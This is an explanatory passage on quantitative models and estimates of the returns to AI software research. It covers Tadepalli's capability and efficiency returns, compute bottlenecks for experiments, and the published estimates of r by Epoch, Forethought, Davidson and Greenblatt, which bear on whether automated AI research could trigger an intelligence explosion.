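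The data on research computing power are the weakest. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as for training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply this ratio to every developer in every year. If the real ratio was constant, its size would not affect σ. But if it changed much, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because using a fixed ratio in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

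The assumption also makes the frontier model look better than it is. The model explains 98% of the variation in the data, but training computing power appears on both sides of its equation, because research computing power is assumed to be a third of training computing power. On the other hand, if raw computing power were the right measure, adding training computing power to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but it changed the estimate completely. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two models.

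Even a reliable estimate of σ would be hard to apply to a software intelligence explosion. In the data, computing power per researcher rose, whereas in an explosion the hardware stays fixed while AI labour grows by factors of thousands. The formula assumes σ is the same in both situations. A laboratory that readily buys more chips per researcher might still find little for a thousand extra researchers to do on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ more directly.

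### Tasks that only people can do

Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks besides computing power for experiments: human labour, the hardware that runs AI researchers, the hardware that trains new models, and high-quality data. They also cite an argument that data will not hold progress back, because most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have.

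*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, models the shortage of human labour. Tadepalli objects to the assumption that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can't do however many copies there are.

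In this model, an explosion requires AI to improve in both capability (the share of tasks it can do) and efficiency (its output per unit of computing power on those tasks). It occurs if and only if two returns are both above 1:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- λ and β are the duplication and difficulty parameters of the standard equation.
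- η, which has nothing to do with the reproduction factor of a reactor, is the percentage rise in AI's output per unit of computing power when the technology level A rises by 1%.
- μ (mu) is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do when A rises by 1%.
- σ is again an elasticity of substitution, but between research tasks instead of between labour and experiments. Tadepalli assumes that it is between 0 and 1, so the tasks are complements.

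If A measures AI's output per unit of hardware, as in the standard model, η is 1 and the efficiency returns equal λ/β, which is r. The capability returns are an additional requirement, which the standard model leaves out because it starts with AI doing all the research.

The next table illustrates both for 100 human researchers and σ = 0.5. The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Tadepalli's formula for the most research that people and AI can do together. AI labour is measured in human researchers, and 100 people working without AI produce an output of 100.

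| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 900 | AI labour of 9,000 | AI labour of 90,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 396 | 400 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5,263 | 9,174 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 9,100 | 84,104 | 1,000,000 |

The top row shows why efficiency alone is not enough. A hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output by only 11%, because people still have to do half the tasks. In the row below, people do a tenth of the tasks, and the ceiling on output is 10,000. All 100 researchers can work on that tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour as it would if the researchers were spread across all the tasks. Those tasks are also only a tenth of the work, which raises the ceiling by another factor of ten. At this value of σ, halving the share of tasks that only people can do always quadruples the ceiling. An explosion requires that share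 to shrink fast enough that the ceiling rises faster than the difficulty of research.

Greater capability alone is not enough either, as the column for an AI labour of 900 shows. With 100 people and the equivalent of 900 more researchers, total output cannot exceed 1,000, however many tasks AI learns to do. Once AI can do 90% of tasks, learning more only spreads the same AI workforce more thinly. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers is fixed, so progress keeps slowing as discoveries get harder.

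Output rises from 360 to 5,263 to 84,104 down the table's diagonal, as AI labour and the share of tasks increase together. In this model, research never becomes fully automated, yet software can still reach infinity at a finite date if the part left to people shrinks fast enough. The speed of automation therefore matters, and developers can measure it long before automation is complete.

Tadepalli's two returns therefore combine differently from the factors of k. Within each return, the parameters multiply, so a high η can make up for a high β. But the smaller return alone determines whether growth eventually accelerates. With capability returns of 3 and efficiency returns of 0.9, the product is 2.7, well above the threshold, but the model gives a fizzle. Progress may still speed up for a while before the smaller return dominates.

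This difference also affects how people might slow the process down. An engineer can lower k by reducing any of its factors, and control rods reduce f. In Tadepalli's model, reducing the larger return doesn't affect the eventual acceleration until it becomes the smaller one. Tadepalli suggests that a policymaker wanting to prevent an explosion could limit efficiency, because the paper estimates that it is the more likely bottleneck.

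In the model, Tadepalli still treats better work on a single task as equivalent to more work, so the objection about first-year students applies to each task separately. For example, an AI with better judgement than any person about which research to pursue would count only as more efficient at choosing research.

The model's largest omission is experiments. All its computing power runs AI researchers, so even an AI that met both conditions could run out of experiments. As a rough extension that is not in the paper, suppose research input combines Tadepalli's research output with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, at equal weights and with an elasticity of substitution of 1. This would halve both returns, so each would have to exceed 2 as Tadepalli calculates them. With an elasticity below 1, no value of either return would be enough.

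### Whether AI can get around a shortage of experiments

Forethought offers several replies to the argument that experiments would hold back an explosion. One is that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If algorithms improved so much that a laptop could train a system the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

How much this helps depends on whether useful experiments stay the same size. Suppose each doubling of software halves the computing power needed to train a given system. If researchers can keep learning from systems of that size, the same hardware runs twice as many experiments while the AI workforce also doubles. Research input then doubles for any value of σ, and the threshold returns to r = 1. But if researchers need experiments near the frontier, the gain disappears. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms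 increase the effective computing power behind experiments and behind the largest models by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

The truth could lie between these cases. Suppose each doubling of software brings only half a doubling of experiments, because useful experiments get larger, but more slowly than frontier models do. If labour and experiments are complements, the number of experiments eventually limits progress, and it follows from their equation that growth accelerates only if r is above 2. If each doubling of software brings only a quarter of a doubling of experiments, r has to be above 4.

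Another reply is that researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems might become good enough at such predictions to skip most large experiments.

Whitfill and Wu include extrapolation in their frontier model. If a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run is equally informative, a developer can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This gain is large but happens only once, and a constant ability to extrapolate does not change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. To supply half a doubling of experiments for each doubling of software, the size of run needed would have to shrink a thousandfold over twenty doublings of software, for example from a thousandth of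 full size to a millionth.

The GPT-4 result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because predicting how a known design will perform at larger scale is easier than discovering whether a new design will work. If some techniques help only at large scale, as the comparison of image recognition studies suggested, researchers would reject them after small experiments.

Abundant AI labour could also make each experiment more valuable. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could find bugs before a run starts, choose the most promising ideas, stop runs as soon as the important results are in, and compare each result with everything already known. Some of these gains are limited. If a third of computing power now goes to runs spoiled by bugs, eliminating every bug would increase the number of useful runs by half, and more debugging could add nothing further. Choosing experiments better could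 help more. If one idea in twenty works, a researcher who could always pick the right one would need only a twentieth as many runs, but this gain could be made only once. For further gains, AI would have to learn more from each run or have better ideas to test.

Researchers could also turn to work that needs little computing power, such as prompting and scaffolding, but Ord's doubts about how long such improvements can continue also apply here.

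Forethought considers its replies partial. To allow for fixed hardware, it roughly halves its best guess for r, to between about 0.5 and 2, and it puts r towards the lower end if progress needs large experiments. Halving r treats the hardware shortage as one more factor, like neutron leakage from a reactor, which is reasonable if σ is close to 1 or useful experiments stay fairly small. But if experiments must grow with frontier models and labour cannot replace them, the loop's multiplication factor keeps falling as AI labour grows, and no single correction to r would be large enough.

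## Estimates of the returns

Forethought's range for r on fixed hardware, about 0.5 to 2, spans the threshold, as do most other published ranges. Fermi's team, by contrast, knew in advance which layer of bricks would bring k to 1. A physicist who knew only that k was between 0.5 and 2 could not tell whether the number of neutrons would halve each generation or grow almost as fast as in a nuclear explosion.

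The returns to software research (r) are harder to estimate than the neutron multiplication factor, largely because the quantities involved are harder to count. Neutrons are all alike, and the team building the reactor could count them again after each layer. Researchers who estimate r have only one history to work from, in which staff, hardware and software all grew at once, and they have no agreed way to count any of the three.

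### Dividing one growth rate by another

The basic method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Forethought gives a simple example that covers algorithms in general, not just AI. For problems with large datasets, the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year over several decades. As a rough measure of research input, Forethought uses American figures for 1970 to 2014, when programming jobs grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold. These all come to roughly 7% a year, so:

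r = 28% / 7% = 4

Counting doublings, as the definition of r requires, gives a slightly lower answer. Efficiency growing at 28% a year doubles every 2.8 years, and a workforce growing at 7% a year doubles every 10.2 years. Efficiency therefore doubles about 3.6 times for each doubling of the workforce.

Forethought advises treating this result especially cautiously. The efficiency figure is fairly solid, but most programmers never invent an algorithm, so the number of programming jobs may be a poor measure of the research behind the efficiency gains. If the number of people who invent algorithms had grown by 14% a year, r would be just under 2.

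### From human researchers to AI researchers

This calculation works best when people, rather than AI systems, do nearly all the research, because the size of the workforce is then a reasonable measure of research input. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli explicitly assumes that AI supplied only a small share of the research during the years he measures. This assumption becomes less accurate as AI does more of the research.

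Applying the result to AI researchers takes further assumptions. The main one is that research labour grows in proportion to software, as the supplement to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out. This is almost true by definition if all improvements make AI cheaper to run. If they make training more efficient instead, the paper has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which it calls "potentially questionable". Existing estimates of r for AI mostly use training efficiency, so they depend on this more doubtful assumption.

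Another assumption is that λ and β stay the same when the workforce becomes enormous. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least two million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. Economists have tested the standard equation on growth of a few per cent a year, not on a jump of that size. Copies of one model might also keep producing the same ideas, which would make λ lower than it is for people.

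The third and most disputed assumption is that hardware growth did not produce the software progress that the calculation attributes to researchers.

### Estimates for individual fields

The first systematic estimates came from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI in 2024. They measured research input by the number of researchers in each field and fitted the standard equation to the record. Forethought reports their central estimates:

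| Field | What the software does | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Recognises images | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learns by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | Plays chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | Find out whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | Finds the best plan within given limits | 1.1 |

Forethought relies mainly on the figure for computer vision, which is closer to today's leading AI than the other fields are. Its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate doesn't rule out a fizzle. The figure for reinforcement learning measures how much practice data a system needs, not how much computing power. For chess, Tadepalli constructs a range of 0.53 to 1.12 from the published margin of error, so that estimate doesn't rule out an explosion.

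In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates of the returns in three fields of AI, using each field's publications to measure research input. Their central estimate was 1.26 for computer vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21), the kind of AI most likely to take over research. The 90% interval for reinforcement learning was 0.38 to 2.71.

Of the three intervals, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1. It accounts for uncertainty in fitting the equation to the data, but not for the possibility that publications are the wrong thing to count or that hardware contributed to the gains.

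### How Forethought reached its ranges

Forethought starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it for gains it leaves out. Better training methods combine with better prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and with techniques that let a model think faster. Forethought thinks these could raise r by a factor of up to two. Measuring efficiency also leaves out much of the improvement in what AI can do, and counting it could plausibly double r again. Applying both adjustments in full would give 5.6, but Forethought's best guess is about 1 to 4. It lowers this to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not get more hardware.

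Tom Davidson has also set out a chain of adjustments, step by step, that leads to the median of 1.2 in his simulations with Tom Houlden:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Developers improve models after their main training | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
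| × 9/16 | Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Returns fall as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

He then divides and multiplies by three to get the range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The final r is close to the initial one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The first two almost triple r, and the last three cut it by 70%. Most of the adjustments rest more on judgement than on data, and a modest change to one can move r across the threshold. The factor of 2 in the second row, for example, lies between estimates of 1.7 and 2.5. If every other step stays the same, using 1.7 gives a final r of about 0.96, and using 2.5 gives about 1.64.

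### How much of the progress came from hardware

Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate using the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. This estimate does not depend on counting publications. They took software efficiency to be growing about threefold a year, staff 2.3-fold and computing power 3.7-fold. In natural logarithms, which make growth rates easy to combine, these are 1.1, 0.85 and 1.3.

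They then guessed that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and used the same share as its weight in producing research. Research input therefore grew at:

2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 = 1.15

The next table shows how much the result depends on the treatment of hardware. The first row, added for comparison, is calculated from their figures.

| Treatment of hardware | Calculation | Result |
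|---|---|---|
| Only labour produces software progress | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Labour and hardware both do, and both keep growing | 1.1 / 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Labour and hardware both do, but hardware stops growing | 0.96 × 1/3 | 0.32 |

Only the last row applies to a software intelligence explosion, because AI researchers would add only to labour, which makes up a third of research input. Ho and Whitfill point out that the same correction would divide all their other central estimates by three, which puts them all below 1. Even the top of the interval for language models would fall from 3.21 to 1.07.

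Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, got a less pessimistic figure by giving computing power a smaller weight. He estimated, from guesses and some informal polling, that researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. This implies a weight of 0.4 on computing power, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, and leaves 0.6 for labour.

He estimated that software efficiency was improving three- to fourfold a year while hardware grew fourfold and the quality-adjusted workforce doubled. He counted the doubled workforce as a speed-up of only 1.6 times, to allow for duplicated work. With software at 3.5-fold a year, the calculation is:

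research input growth = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 = 0.84

r = ln 3.5 / 0.84 = 1.5

r with hardware fixed = 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

Greenblatt's first version of this calculation contained an error and pointed more clearly towards an explosion. Another reader reworked it and got the figure of 0.9, which Greenblatt accepted. This is very close to the threshold. The result rises to 0.99 if software improves fourfold a year, and falls to 0.72 if cutting computing power to a tenth would slow researchers by a factor of 3 instead of 2.5.

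This calculation treats a doubling of training efficiency as one doubling of research labour. Davidson argued that two doublings was a better estimate, and Greenblatt came to agree that this was more likely. Using two doublings would raise the estimate of returns from 0.9 to 1.8, or to about 1.3 if the added labour consists of extra copies that hinder one another. After the exchange, Greenblatt raised his probability that software alone could drive an explosion from roughly 50% to about 60%.

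Greenblatt and the Epoch researchers therefore disagree less about past growth rates than about how much of the progress to attribute to hardware and how much research labour a gain in efficiency is equivalent to. Growth rates alone cannot determine either number.

### Tadepalli's calibration

In October 2026, Tadepalli estimated the efficiency returns and capability returns in his model, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion. For the efficiency returns, the counterpart of r, he divides the annual growth of AI's efficiency on a fixed set of tasks by the annual growth of research staff at leading laboratories, again in natural logarithms:

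efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

AI efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of cumulative research made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing.

The capability returns measure how quickly the share of research that only people can do is shrinking. Nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli infers the rate from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to computing power. To convert time horizons into a share of research, he looks at how working hours divide between short and long tasks in METR's test suite. If his curve for long tasks is right, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people.

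At that pace, software progress alone would shrink the human share of research by about 69% a year, or 1.16 in natural logarithms. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, so his formula divides this rate by 1 − 0.61 = 0.39, and then by the growth of research staff. The result is 3.45, far above the threshold.

To see how uncertain these values are, he ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible inputs.

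| | Baseline | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, leading to an explosion. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse was true in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the range of each input to span the published evidence, and other ranges would give a different percentage. His model also leaves out experiments.

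He considers the finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle more robust, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. But the capability estimate is also weaker than its baseline suggests. Its median in the simulations is only 2.01, because some of the plausible values are much less favourable than the ones he starts from. The curve for long tasks is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If he includes all tasks longer than an hour, the same method gives a flatter curve, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. They also fall to about 1.4 if he assumes that research tasks cannot substitute for each other at all, and to about 0.5 if he makes both changes.

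### Why estimates of efficiency progress differ

The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in these simulations. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

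Tadepalli's baseline is a weighted average of four estimates. The last column of the table gives each estimate divided by his figure for the growth of research staff, which is what r would be if that estimate alone were right.

| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running AI at a fixed level of performance | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
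| Computing power to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image recognition systems | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The first estimate is the most relevant in principle, because the computing power needed to run an AI determines how many AI researchers the hardware can support. It tracks the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better chips. But it covers only a small set of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025, and its 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. The training estimates measure computing power directly and cover about a decade, but a method that reduces the computing power needed to train a model may not reduce the amount needed to run it.

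Uncorrected prices have fallen far more quickly, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task. Tadepalli does not use these figures because they also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in how companies set prices. Prices can also fall because developers spend more on training to save on running costs, either by training a small model for longer or by training it to imitate a larger one. Treating the whole fall in price as software progress would give an r between about 2.6 and 8.

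The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The gains they could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of this improvement came from changes whose benefit grows with computing power. Only a 2.6-fold gain, about 9% a year, would have appeared at any scale. With all the gains included, the study gives a rate of about 2.2-fold a year and an r of 0.93.

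Software progress might not slow to 9% a year if hardware stopped growing. Leading developers already have very large computers, and an innovation that works only at large scale would work on them. The 9% figure would be right only if researchers find such innovations mainly by moving to ever larger scales, which the study can't show.

Estimates also vary by field. Forethought cites OpenAI measurements in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition systems and every 25 days for systems that play the video game Dota. The Dota figure is rougher and covers a much shorter period, and early progress on a new problem is often fast. For language models, Forethought uses a doubling time of six months, roughly halfway between an estimate of eight months for training and one of about four months for the cost of running them.

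The weights matter because the sources disagree so much. If Tadepalli had weighted all four estimates equally, the efficiency returns would have been 0.92. If he had left out the lowest estimate and kept the relative weights of the other three, they would have been 1.26.

The growth of research staff is less uncertain in his simulations, but it depends on which staff are counted. Staff at leading laboratories more than doubled each year after ChatGPT appeared, whereas research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23% a year. Dividing the same efficiency growth by this slower rate would give an r of more than 4. The laboratories use ideas from the rest of the field, so counting only their own staff leaves out some of the research behind their progress. But most people in the sector do not work on the leading models, so counting the whole sector includes too many people.

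### A tenfold acceleration in eighteen months

Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, interpret this evidence more confidently than Tadepalli does. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They conclude that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, although they say this finding relies on limited data and simplified models.

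Averaging the central values of Ho and Whitfill's publication-based estimates for the three fields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as it does at today's pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

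A λ of 1.4 makes this acceleration look faster than r alone would justify. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if people working in parallel helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Forethought uses 0.6, and Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1. If r stays at 1.4 but λ is 0.6, the same tenfold acceleration takes about three years. It also requires around twenty doublings of software instead of eight or nine, and r would have more time to fall before the acceleration is complete.

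The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace of progress. Davidson and Houlden expect progress to become several times faster as soon as AI takes over the research, before any feedback begins.

The paper treats hardware separately and calls the evidence on it mixed. Ho and Whitfill divide r by three to allow for hardware that has stopped growing. The paper doesn't, but it acknowledges that past growth in computing power probably makes existing estimates too high. It also lists reasons they might be too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, and a more capable AI may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. The paper concludes that there is a coherent route to an explosion that is consistent with the evidence, which is a weaker claim than saying the evidence makes an explosion likely.

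The paper also does not add an independent measurement of r. It uses Ho and Whitfill's figures, and Eth and Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, are among its authors. Nearly every estimate uses some form of the same few records of efficiency in computer vision and language models, so their agreement that r is somewhere near 1 is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

### Weak data and proposed experiments

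Ho and Whitfill sharply criticize such estimates, including their own. They argue that nobody measures research input well. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision that a count of language papers would miss. If academic research grew more slowly than research in the laboratories, including it would lower the growth of research input and raise r. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume that it was constant. Progress may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

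They also doubt the equation itself. It sets no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the existing level of software limits how much extra researchers can contribute. This version avoids the absurd result but is harder to fit to data.

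More analysis of the same records is unlikely to settle these questions, so Ho and Whitfill propose experiments:

- Train models with older and newer data and algorithms in controlled combinations, to find out how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, they would think an explosion less likely.
- Give researchers computing budgets of different sizes at random, and compare how much progress they make.
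- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of computing power would hold research back less.

The experiment with random budgets would directly address the largest disagreement. Greenblatt's figure of 2.5 is in effect a guess that having a tenth of the computing power would slow researchers down by a factor of 2.5. If that guess is right, λ is 1 and the simple model with constant weights holds, then labour has a weight of 0.6, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models becomes 1.13 on fixed hardware. If the slowdown were fivefold, the weight would be 0.3 and the result 0.57.

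Such an experiment would have to run long enough for researchers to adapt, because people who suddenly lose most of their computing power may do badly at first and then find ways to work with less. The third experiment would be expensive, because testing whether an algorithm works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size. Few organisations can afford one, and Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to resolve the debate completely.

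AI companies already have some of the missing information. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring them to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. These figures would replace guesses such as the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill use for computing power, but only to the extent that companies spend efficiently.

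One reader of Ho and Whitfill's proposal doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. The reader preferred to study the tasks that AI would have to take over and the obstacles to automating them, such as AI's need for large amounts of data and its difficulty in continuing to learn after training. Such work would help predict the automation share, s, and therefore when the feedback loop might close, but it would reveal less about r.
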